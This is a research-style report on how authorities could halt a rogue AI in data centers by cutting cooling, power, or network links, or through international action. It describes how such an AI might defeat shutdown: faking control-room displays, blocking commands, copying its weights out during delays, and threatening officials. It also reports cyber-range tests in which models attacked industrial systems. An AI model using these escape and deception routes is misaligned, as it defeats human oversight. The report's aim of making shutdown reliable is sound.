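Sites can delay overheating with tanks of cold water. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026), by an engineer at the consultancy Cundall, describes computer models of a site losing mains power. Without tanks or battery-backed pumps, temperatures passed the industry's limits within seconds. Tanks helped the most, and the model's water temperatures came within 0.2°C of those in a live test. But a tank would have to hold about 1,200 tonnes of water, nearly half an Olympic swimming pool, to absorb the heat of the campus's 83 MW of computing for ten minutes while warming by 10°C.

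### Air cooling and liquid cooling

Ride-through time is how long computers keep working normally after their cooling fails. Davis and Bizo (2023) estimate it for several designs in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*. They work for the Uptime Institute, which rates the reliability of data centers. ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, gives other estimates in *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals.

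| Cooling design | What fails | Ride-through time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled hall | Cooling units | At least a minute, often several | ASHRAE |
| Water-cooled plates on the chips, as in the NVL72 | Coolant pumps | Seconds | Davis and Bizo |
| Cooled plates on older 160 W servers | Coolant flow | About 30 seconds | ASHRAE |
| Plates with a coolant that boils | Coolant pumps | 30 to 60 seconds | Davis and Bizo |
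| Servers submerged in a tank of fluid | Coolant pumps | Minutes, sometimes tens of minutes | Davis and Bizo |

The 30-second figure is the only one in the table that ASHRAE calls a measurement, and it comes from servers that ran much cooler than today's. ASHRAE wanted new research with chips of up to 1,000 watts because nobody had published data on how fast coolant can safely warm after a failure. Until those tests are done, "seconds" is a well-founded estimate for an NVL72 rack.

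Lin, Zhang and VanGilder explain in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* that air-cooled halls heat up faster if they pack in more power, start with warmer air or keep hot and cold air apart.

According to Davis and Bizo, most data centers have backup batteries for their computers but not for their cooling, so in a power cut the cooling stops for up to a minute until the generators start. An air-cooled hall can easily keep running during that time, but some liquid-cooled racks cannot. Designers of AI sites therefore have reason to connect the pumps to batteries as well, and a utility that cuts the power should not expect the pause in cooling to stop the chips.

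### Slowing down and switching off

AI chips contain temperature sensors and protect themselves from overheating. A chip that gets too hot first slows down to produce less heat, which engineers call throttling. If it keeps warming, it switches itself off. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 5 kW module weighing 25 kg in space would use up a 25-degree margin in about a minute. It concludes that the hardware has to cut its own power within seconds and that moving the work to other machines would take too long.

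Overheating usually halts the computation without erasing the weights stored on the drives. According to QCT, liquid cools the main chips in an NVL72 rack, while fans cool the drives. A rack that loses only its liquid cooling would therefore overheat its chips long before its drives. The shutdown erases the chips' working memory, as a power cut would.

Davis and Bizo list chip damage as a possible result, alongside throttling and protective shutdown. An expert quoted by Data Center Dynamics also warns of permanent damage when liquid cooling fails. Neither gives a rate of damage, so an operator cannot predict how many chips would survive.

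Throttling also makes a partial cut less effective, and whoever controls the computers could make the remaining cooling go further by switching most of them off, as with diesel. If a tenth of the campus's cooling kept running, it could serve about 56 racks, enough for roughly 170,000 agents. NVIDIA says that warm-water cooling can reduce or remove the need for chillers in many climates. At a site that rarely uses its chillers, stopping them might have no effect, and the operator would have to stop the pumps.

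### Cooling failures with known times

Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one cooling failure, and the times below come from it. On 15 July 2026, US Pacific time, the voltage dropped for three milliseconds at a Dutch data center that housed some of Google's cloud services. The chillers' controller went offline and the chilled-water pumps stopped. The backup cooling was unavailable because of construction work.

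| Time since the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 41 minutes | Network switches pass 60°C |
| 45 minutes | Customers of one service begin to lose their connections |
| 1 hour 8 minutes | Six storage clusters shut themselves down because of the heat |
| 2 hours 5 minutes | The hall reaches 44°C, above the safe limit for the machines |
| 3 hours 31 minutes | Engineers have switched off every machine they can reach |
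| 4 hours 41 minutes | The cooling has recovered |

Staff restarted the pumps by switching them from automatic to manual control. All six storage clusters came back healthy, and the interruption lasted just under 15 hours. One row of machines had also lost power, so heat did not cause all of the disruption.

The hall took far longer to overheat than the ride-through times in the table suggest, probably because it held ordinary servers and storage at a much lower density than AI racks. A rogue AI in a hall like that would have had time to react. In three and a half hours, it could send the 525 GB model file three times at 1 Gbit/s, although the failing switches might have prevented this. On the liquid-cooled rack, it could send about 12 GB in 97 seconds at the same speed.

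An earlier failure followed a similar course at a Google data center in London, where several redundant cooling systems failed during extreme heat on 19 July 2022. According to Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2022), engineers first shut down some low-priority virtual machines to reduce the heat. About three and a half hours after the first alert, they powered down the affected data center to avoid damage and a longer outage. They repaired the cooling four hours later, but the cloud services returned only 18 hours 23 minutes after the power-down, and the last few machines took more than 35 hours.

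Hospitals can take much longer to recover. ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* reports that two London hospitals took six weeks to restore all their services after heat disabled their data centers in 2022.

The best-known case is the cooling failure on 28 November 2025 at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, which stopped trading on the CME derivatives exchange for more than ten hours. CyrusOne said staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose. CME said in a statement quoted by The Edge Singapore that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers then failed.

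AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in Northern Virginia in May 2026. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports that a cooling failure caused overheating and that servers lost power. AWS first reported the problem at 5:25 p.m. Pacific time on 7 May, according to the technology news site The Stack. Nearly 29 hours later, AWS had marked the incident resolved, but a small number of virtual machines and storage volumes were still impaired, according to Couchbase's *Performance Degradation in AWS US-EAST-1 (AZ use1-az4)* (2026), the log of an affected customer.

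None of these reports identifies the hall as full of liquid-cooled AI racks, so estimates of the shortest ride-through times still come from models and from tests of older servers. ASHRAE expects failure data to be hard to collect because companies are reluctant to admit to any failures.

In both of Google's cases, engineers switched off the machines that were still running before the heat could shut them down. Operators normally do this when cooling fails by accident, and this practice is the main argument against cutting the cooling deliberately.

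### Who can stop the cooling, and for whom

An operator who cooperates with a lawful order could halt the campus's chips within minutes by stopping the coolant pumps, whereas waiting for the diesel to run out would take two or three days. But an operator willing to stop the pumps should also be willing to open the breakers behind the batteries, which is just as fast and doesn't overheat anything. An authority outside the site can do little about the cooling, because cutting off the water would work only at some sites, and even there the site's tanks would delay the effect.

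Stopping the cooling is therefore a second choice for when the breakers cannot shut down the racks. The site's electrical drawings may be wrong, for instance, or the racks may contain batteries that keep them running after staff open the circuits. Pumps and chillers often stand in separate plant rooms or outdoors, so staff may be able to reach them without entering the machine room. Losing coolant also stops a rack no matter which of its power supplies is still live.

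At a colocation site, it may be unclear who controls the coolant. A coolant distribution unit uses pumps and a heat exchanger to pass heat from the racks' coolant loop to the building's water. According to Davis and Bizo, some of these units belong to the building and serve many racks, while others come built into the customer's equipment. If the unit is built into the customer's equipment, the building's operator may be able to shut off only the building's water, and the customer's pumps would keep the warming coolant moving. Schulz and Ye (2026), writing for the colocation company Equinix in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, stress that customers, manufacturers and site operators have to coordinate on such systems.

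The shared equipment also determines how many other customers lose service. In an Uptime Institute reference design published by Data Center Forum, 18 racks of 130 kW share one coolant loop. Stopping that loop to halt the leased rack would also halt the other 17, but closing the valves on the leased rack alone would spare them. The campus's 560 racks would need about 31 such loops. Each loop has a spare pumping unit, so the operator would have to stop several units per loop. Operators are adding more spares. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that CyrusOne installed extra cooling redundancy at Aurora within days of the failure.

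None of this helps with the 1,000 scattered servers. Each has its own fans that blow room air across its parts, so there is no shared cooling loop to stop. A 10 kW server in a closed room could eventually overheat if somebody turned off the air conditioning, but an open window or a cheap fan might prevent that. Anyone close enough to turn off the air conditioning could also unplug the server.

### An orderly power-down

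If the operator cooperates, an orderly power-down is nearly always better than stopping the cooling. Staff first cut the network connections. They can then copy the working memory of a few machines as evidence, stop the programs, switch off the servers and open the breakers, leaving the pumps running until everything is cool. Opening the breakers also stops any server that didn't respond to the shutdown command. In the Dutch incident, Google's engineers needed 55 minutes to switch off the machines they could reach.

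An operator who stops the cooling has none of this control. The machines stop in whatever order they overheat, and an operator who damages a customer's rack may face a claim. Restarting can also be slow. Wild describes sites in Sydney where the water became so hot during a failure that the restarted chillers shut down again within minutes.

The cooling system is more useful after a power-down, when it can confirm that the chips have stopped. QCT gives a maximum flow of 130 litres a minute for an NVL72 rack. At that rate, water leaves a fully loaded rack about 14 degrees warmer than it entered, while a rack drawing 10 kW would warm it by about one degree. If the water leaves no warmer than it entered, the rack is off or nearly off. Staff can check this with a thermometer on the pipe, without relying on the servers' own reports.

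## When the control systems themselves are compromised

A thermometer on the coolant pipe is a useful check because operators get nearly all their other information about a building from computers, and they send most commands through computers too. Opening a distant breaker or stopping a chiller usually depends on an industrial control system, the computers that monitor and operate physical equipment, and the order arrives over an office network. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI agent might compromise the IT that carries a shutdown order. The cut could then fail even if the authority had the legal power and the right address.

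### The computers behind each cut

A utility dispatcher opens a breaker by clicking on a diagram in a control room. The command goes to a controller at the substation, which moves the breaker and reports its new position. Often nobody is at the substation to check the breaker itself. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, describes the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid as typically unmanned.

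At the campus, a building management system does similar work for the pumps and chillers, and sometimes for the door locks. Network engineers log in to routers from their desks. All these people get their instructions by phone, email or chat, which may run over the network they are about to cut.

In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers for about six hours. The outage also disabled the engineers' internal tools, so the company had to send people to the sites, where its own physical security slowed them down.

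| What the authority wants to cut | Computers that carry the command | How to do it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Control-room software and a controller at the substation | A crew opens the breaker on site |
| Cooling | Building management system | Staff stop the pumps at their own panels |
| Network | Remote logins to routers, or the cloud provider's software | Staff unplug the cables |
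| Any of these, by order | Email, chat and phones | A messenger, or a separate phone or radio |

An intruder in the control systems can block a dispatcher's command to open a breaker, which leaves the power on. The dispatcher will probably notice and can send a crew, but the AI may copy itself elsewhere before the crew arrives.

A false display is more dangerous because nobody knows that a crew is needed. The screen shows an open breaker and a rack cooling down while the chips keep running, and officials might lift other measures because they believe the danger has passed. Iran's gateway similarly misled outside researchers by answering for machines that were not there.

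A rogue AI that has taken over the control room could use it to disconnect a town as well as the campus, to draw repair crews away or to threaten the people ordering its shutdown. This is conjecture for an AI, but human attackers have already cut off other people's electricity.

### Attacks on real control systems

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 230,000 people. They also damaged devices that the control rooms needed to close the breakers remotely, and flooded a call center with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies ran parts of their networks manually for months afterward.

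A second attack, in December 2016, hit a transmission substation near Kyiv. This time malicious software sent the commands by itself. Staff again switched to manual control and restored power in just over an hour.

These two cases are the best evidence that people can work around compromised controls. But the Ukrainian crews had an easier job than a shutdown crew would, because everyone at the sites wanted the power back. A crew sent to disconnect a campus against its operator's wishes could reach only the utility's breaker, and the campus's backup generators would start as soon as that breaker opened.

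On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged controllers at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. The grid companies could no longer monitor or operate the sites remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 GW, or 12 times the campus's demand, and reports that some equipment was beyond repair. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the sites had stopped.

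Poland is the more worrying precedent for an authority that wants to switch something off. Equipment that loses its remote controls often keeps doing what it was doing. That is good for the owner of a wind farm, but it also means that a campus whose utility breaker had lost its controller would stay connected to the grid.

The same attackers tried to destroy data at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, but the plant's security software blocked the attack. A Russian-aligned group's attempt to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden in spring 2025 also failed, according to the SANS Institute, which trains security staff.

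Several smaller targets have suffered physical effects in 2026. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant 'should concern every organization'* describes a campaign against water systems in more than a dozen American states, in which several utilities could no longer monitor their equipment and some of it shut down. It also reports that a small British gas generator stopped for four days in July. The press attributed both incidents to hackers linked to Iran, and the British government said little about how the generator failed.

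Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that American agencies have been tracking a group they believe is affiliated with Iran, and that the FBI also found manipulated data on operators' screens. The closest case to an attack on a data center's chillers was in France, where hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions it only briefly.

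| Attack | Failure | Extent | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Mechanism turned against its owners; commands blocked | About 230,000 people without power | Up to six hours, by hand |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Mechanism turned against its owners | Part of Kyiv without power | Just over an hour, by hand |
| Poland, December 2025 | Commands blocked | At least 30 sites, about 1.2 GW | No outage, but some devices beyond repair |
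| American water systems, 2026 | Commands blocked; operators' view lost | More than 30 utilities; pressure loss and flooding at some | Unclear |
| British gas generator, July 2026 | Not disclosed | One small plant, no effect on wider supply | Four days |

Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to an AI, and none aimed at a data center's off switch.

### AI models on simulated industrial networks

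Attacks like these have required skilled people and long preparation. At the Polish heat plant, suspicious activity began about nine months before the attempt to destroy data, but CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. Tests in 2026 measured how much of this work AI models can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, called Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, reports that Anthropic's model failed to complete it. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber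 evaluation*.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the result is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI's simulations were also easier than attacking a real utility would be. The networks were small, the model started with access to them, and there were no defenders or defensive software. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real intruder might lose its access.

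A harder range, Zero Energy, followed in December. Despite its name, it simulated an office network and had no industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

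This range had automated protection on its machines, but no staff or AI responded to alerts. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' security features, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

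The December result still matters for industrial systems because the earlier model got stuck on office computers. A company's office network is also where a shutdown order would arrive. Computing power is not an obstacle, since a single eight-chip server can generate that many tokens in a day. That does not establish whether a model anyone can download could match GPT-6.2 Astra.

Booz Allen, an American government contractor that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI models on real equipment in its Virginia laboratory, which imitates a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, working controllers and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight goals the company set, including moving the arm, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in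 just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a gateway with live connections to 14 industrial devices and recognized that it could command the controllers among them while making the operators' screens show false information.

The 16 minutes do not include any physical action, because the models had to wait for human approval before anything physical happened. Firewalls and other defenses slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another way. A local setting on one machine blocked a remote command to start a motor. Help Net Security also describes a real attack in which an intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to find the management interface of a water system in Mexico. There was no evidence that the intruder reached the controls.

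Frenos, a company that sells industrial security, tested only whether models could plan an attack from information the company supplied. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of ten models built complete plans in roughly 90% of attempts. The best open-weight model did so in 36.2%. Yeni Şafak notes that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the model did not have.

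If that gap is real, a rogue AI running a downloaded model on the scattered servers would threaten control systems less than a stolen frontier model on the campus would. The gap may not last, because open models have tended to catch up with closed ones within months.

### Whether a kill switch is a prize for attackers

A Washington Examiner op-ed predicts in its title that an AI kill switch will cause doomsday instead of stopping it. The prediction is extreme, but the worry behind it is serious. A mechanism that can halt important computers on command is useful to anyone who can forge the command, including a hostile government, a blackmailer or an AI that wants to disable its competitors.

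A shutdown switch's value to an attacker depends on how many sites one command can reach. A central switch for northern Virginia's data centers could disconnect more load at once than the 3,800 MW that PJM lost in July 2026. The proposals in Congress and Parliament would leave the switch with each developer or data center, so an attacker would gain most by impersonating the official who gives the order.

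Attackers already have similar targets in the equipment that lets Texas utilities disconnect large customers and in smart meters with remote switches. An AI law would add more, so the practical question is how to build the new equipment securely.

**Manual switches.** An intruder on the network cannot operate a switch that works only by hand on site. Gruetzemacher proposes that all large power generation and distribution should keep a physical rapid shutdown, under human control, that nobody can bypass by cyber means alone. The motor in Booz Allen's laboratory that would not start remotely is a small example of this. Manual switches are slow to use where no staff are present, and with a thousand scattered servers, someone would have to visit each one. They also do not protect against an employee whom the AI has deceived or bribed. A manual switch behind the batteries would be a sensible requirement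 at the campus, which has staff around the clock.

**Separate communications.** The person at the switch also needs to receive the order over a channel that the AI cannot read or imitate. In Poland, grid companies typically require communication with wind and solar substations to pass through simple serial links, which makes it harder for an intruder at a substation to reach the grid company's own network. Private networks are not necessarily safe, however. CERT Polska (2026) later disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant through a previously unobserved route that involved a private mobile network. A phone call to a number agreed in advance, with a code word never stored on a computer, would be harder to fake, but it would be useless if the authority had also cut the telephone network, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan.

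**Two-person authorization.** Requiring two people to agree makes a forged order less likely to succeed, but it also makes a real one easier to obstruct. Suppose that each key holder answers in time with a probability of 90%, and that an attacker can deceive any one of them with a probability of 10%:

| Rule | A genuine order goes through | A forged order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 90% | 10% |
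| Both of two people | 81% | 1% |
| Any two of three people | 97% | 3% |

Letting any two of three people act is better by both measures than relying on one person. But the calculation assumes that deceiving one person does not make it easier to deceive the next. If all three use the same compromised email system, a single forged message might convince all of them. Key holders should therefore work for different organizations and confirm the order by different means.

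Gruetzemacher suggests dual control with physical authentication for restarting after a shutdown. With a rogue AI, a mistaken restart is usually harder to repair than a mistaken shutdown, so a site could let one person stop the machines but require two to start them.

Gruetzemacher's rule for circuit breakers is that tampering should leave the system disconnected. Designers can build this rule into hardware that runs only while it keeps receiving a signed permission signal from outside, so that blocking the signal stops the machine. Gruetzemacher proposes something similar for autonomous robots, with periodic authorization that the hardware enforces and software cannot override.

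A design that shuts the site down when its controls fail makes sabotage simple, because breaking the switch has the same effect as using it. The critics' objection is strongest here. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on what else would shut down. At a campus that trains models, a false shutdown wastes money and time. In a building that also hosts hospital records, it could endanger patients, so the mechanism should cover only the AI racks. On the grid, where a false trip could black out a city, the usual practice of keeping equipment running when its controls fail is more defensible.

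### Drills and signs that the switch still works

A switch that nobody has used may have failed years ago. Regular tests can find a seized breaker, a changed phone number or a second cable that is missing from the drawings. A campus could keep operating during the exercises that Sobel's amendment calls for if it shut down a few racks at a time in rotation.

A good drill measures the time from the shutdown order, preferably given at night and without warning, to confirmation by an independent instrument that the machines have stopped. For a power cut, the instrument could be a meter that does not report through the building management system. For a network cut, someone outside the building should try to connect to the racks, and someone inside should try to connect to outside networks.

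Some drills should assume that the control screens are showing false readings. Staff would have to check the breakers and pumps in person and reach one another without the company's phones or chat. Such practice could have helped Facebook's engineers during the 2021 outage, which also took down the company's internal tools. Thousands of military defenders rehearse attacks on control systems at Locked Shields, NATO's annual cyber defense exercise in Estonia, which has included a live industrial control environment from the SANS Institute since 2025. Data center technicians and utility crews would need an equivalent at their own sites.

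Successful drills are limited evidence that a shutdown switch will work. If a switch works in 12 quarterly drills in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Sixty monthly drills without a failure would lower that limit to about 5%. Both figures cover only ordinary faults, because an intruder could let every drill succeed and then block the command in a real emergency.

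Testing the defenses against an attacker therefore requires someone to play the attacker. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a model water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, testers can rerun the same attacks after changing the defenses to see whether the change helped. The same method would suit a copy of the campus's shutdown controls, since letting an AI practice attacks on the real ones would be risky.

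Between drills, an authority can look for signs that somebody has tampered with the mechanism. The FBI recommends that water utilities review the programs on their controllers for unauthorized changes. A data center could do the same by comparing its controllers' programs with a copy stored offline. Other signs include a controller that stops reporting, a login at an unusual hour, and a power reading inconsistent with the coolant temperature. Polish investigators found that someone had tried to log in at some of the wind and solar sites on 25 December, four days before the attack. An operator who noticed these attempts would have had time to send someone to check the equipment by hand.

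## Data centers in other countries

A manual switch and a trained crew help an authority only if it can send the crew to the site. If the data center is in another country, the people who operate the breakers answer to a different government.

### Where the machines are and who owns them

By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Data on where the computers are is older and less complete. In spring 2025, about 75% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers was in the United States, 15% was in China, and the remaining 10% was elsewhere. The list covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners publish little about their machines.

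If the 1,000 scattered servers followed the same pattern, 750 would be in the United States, 150 in China and 100 elsewhere. If an American authority shut down all 750, the other 250 could still run about 15,000 agents. The real split could be very different, because the list covers large clusters and not single servers.

A single data center can also involve companies and users from several countries. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building the Stargate UAE campus, which OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate with American chips. Users anywhere in the world could then rent computing time there.

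American policy is changing this pattern, though in no clear direction. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep Chinese firms from using them through data centers there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The exemption should raise the American-owned share of new sites in those countries, which would put more of them within reach of an order from Washington. But on 20 November President Trump said his administration would not allow American companies to build data centers overseas, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If that became policy, foreign companies would own the new sites, putting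 them out of reach of such an order.

### The host state's monopoly and the ways around it

A state may pass laws about what people do abroad, but it may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this rule in 1927, when it decided a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. A state therefore needs the host country's permission to send officials into a foreign data center to open a breaker. Governments disagree about whether the rule also forbids hacking a foreign server to switch it off. France thinks such an operation can violate sovereignty, while Britain has said since 2018 that international law contains no specific ban.

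An owner needs nobody's permission to stop its own machines and can usually do so from another continent. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, hosting a model in Britain does not prevent a foreign company from connecting to the data center and shutting the service down.

If a parent company can switch off machines in its foreign data centers remotely, its home government can order it to do so. American courts have long ordered companies to hand over records they keep abroad. After Microsoft resisted a warrant for emails stored in Ireland, Congress confirmed in the CLOUD Act of 2018 that companies must hand over such data wherever they store it. The act covers only the disclosure of data, so an order to switch off machines would need another legal basis.

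The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was based on export law. It barred only foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell them from American users, so everyone lost access, including British customers, without any British decision. Mondaq notes that governments' power over systems hosted abroad is less clear. The EU's AI Act lets authorities order the withdrawal of some high-risk systems, but it is uncertain how they would enforce such an order against a system hosted outside the EU.

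A host state can forbid the local subsidiary to comply. The EU already forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

Export conditions work more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That is about enough to fill the 100 MW campus. A government could also require buyers to shut the chips down on request, but chips already delivered would keep running if a buyer refused. The exporting government could then only withhold further shipments, spare parts and software updates.

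Contracts can help a provider that wants to act. Anthropic's standard terms, quoted by Mondaq, let it suspend a customer if the law prohibits the service, and exclude its liability for the customer's losses. A colocation contract could include a similar clause for loss of control, which would reassure an operator worried about a lawsuit. The clause would give the operator a right to act, but a foreign government could not enforce it.

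Finally, a government can ask the other country for help. Many countries have treaties under which they gather evidence or seize equipment for each other's prosecutors. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfill such requests. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its members to keep a contact point available at any hour. These contact points are faster but mostly useful for preserving evidence. Police can act together quickly if they have prepared. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries jointly took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers. A rogue AI might not leave them time to prepare.

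### A campus in the Gulf and a server out of reach

Suppose the 100 MW campus is in the Gulf. An American cloud company owns the machines, and a state-backed local firm owns the building and its power equipment. An American agency discovers that a rogue AI is running there.

The agency should first call the cloud company's headquarters, which can stop the programs remotely within minutes unless the AI has taken over the company's management software. If it has, someone on site has to cut the power. When it is 5 p.m. in Washington, it is the middle of the night in the Gulf, and the local firm's technicians do not take orders from the U.S. government.

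The host government then decides. A Gulf government may own much of the utility and the building firm, so a single minister could perhaps have the breakers behind the batteries opened within an hour or two, which is probably faster than getting an American court order. But the minister may want evidence that the AI is dangerous, and the agency may not want to explain how it found out. The host government's own services may also run on the campus. Threatening to withhold future chips would put real pressure on the minister, but probably not in time to stop the AI from copying itself.

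The second case is a single 10 kW server in a country that has no interest in helping. A shell company rents the server from a hosting firm that ignores complaints.

| Route | American-owned campus in the Gulf | Server in an uncooperative state |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's remote shutdown | Minutes, if the management software still responds | The owner is unknown or unwilling |
| Order to a parent company | Works unless the host state forbids it | No parent company within reach |
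| Export conditions | Strong pressure over months | None, if somebody smuggled the chips in |
| Contract terms | Protect an operator that wants to act | The hosting firm has no wish to use them |
| Request to the host state | Hours, if it agrees | No answer |
| Pressure on outside carriers | Possible, but also cuts off other customers | Possible until the firm finds another carrier |

Pressing carriers to disconnect a server in another country is the only measure likely to do much against it. In November 2008 two carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers controlled much of the world's spam, and spam fell by about two-thirds within a day. A few days later McColo briefly came back online through another carrier, and security researchers saw large amounts of data leaving for Russia. A rogue AI would need only one brief reconnection like this to send its weights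 elsewhere.

An authority might reasonably leave that server running and deal with its sixty agents the way police deal with gangs in countries that won't cooperate, by protecting victims, blocking payments and arresting any accomplices who travel abroad.

### The British government's objection

The British government also argued against a domestic shutdown power mainly on the grounds that its reach would be limited. When Tim Clement-Jones proposed the power in the House of Lords, the Cabinet Office answered on 11 September 2026 that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) added that blocking models in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Officials said they were still considering narrower measures.

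Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, similarly expects superintelligent systems built in the United States to overwhelm a country that has switched off its own, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

Supporters of the amendment reply that the state should at least control what runs on its own soil. LBC quotes Clement-Jones as saying that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". According to ITPro, he told the BBC that the proposal was a "vital safety net" that would halt a runaway system before it compromised national infrastructure.

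The government's reply is right about models that run abroad, but it does not cover a system in a British data center that is attacking British hospitals. British authorities could reach those machines, and no other government could lawfully switch them off. Other countries would also depend on Britain to act if the system attacked them. If every government reasoned as the Cabinet Office did, nobody would have the legal power to stop a rogue AI anywhere.

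Kokotajlo's objection is harder to answer because it concerns a system too strong for any one country to stop. A domestic switch would help against such a system only if many host countries had one and used them at about the same time. Even a weaker system could leave a British data center in minutes over a fast connection. The amendment would therefore be most useful against a system that officials catch early or one too large to move. The benefit is limited, but keeping the legal power in reserve would have few drawbacks if Parliament could prevent its misuse.

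The American and British bills to ban superintelligence also call for international agreement, since one country's rules are not enough, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Andrea Miotti, whose group ControlAI drafted the British bill, goes further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writing that a ban at home needs an international policy to "prevent and deter" development anywhere. Deterrence implies a threat against states that refuse to comply.

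### Force as a last resort

A government that cannot persuade the host state could sabotage the data center or attack it. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. If the host state neither built the AI nor wants it, self-defense would be a doubtful justification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, nonetheless argued in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce a worldwide moratorium.

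In March 2026 drones hit large commercial data centers, apparently for the first time in any war. Iran launched them in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. The strikes impaired two of the three groups of data centers in its Emirati cloud region, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

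At the first Emirati site, the fire service cut the power to the building and shut off its generators while it fought the fire. That stopped the machines at once, which cutting the grid supply alone would not have done. Firefighters could do the same at a data center that had not been hit by a drone if the host state asked them to.

Amazon's advice to its customers also shows why an attack on one site might not stop a rogue AI. Customers with a copy of their software and data elsewhere could resume work, and so could an AI with a copy elsewhere. Iran's strikes hit ordinary cloud facilities and were not meant to stop a program, so they are better evidence of the physical damage an attack can do than of its effect on an AI. An attacker also couldn't be sure that the drives holding the weights had been destroyed, and would probably lose any evidence of where other copies were.

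In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to reach superintelligence first and dominate the others. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and strike the data centers if all else failed. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. They also recommended building large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

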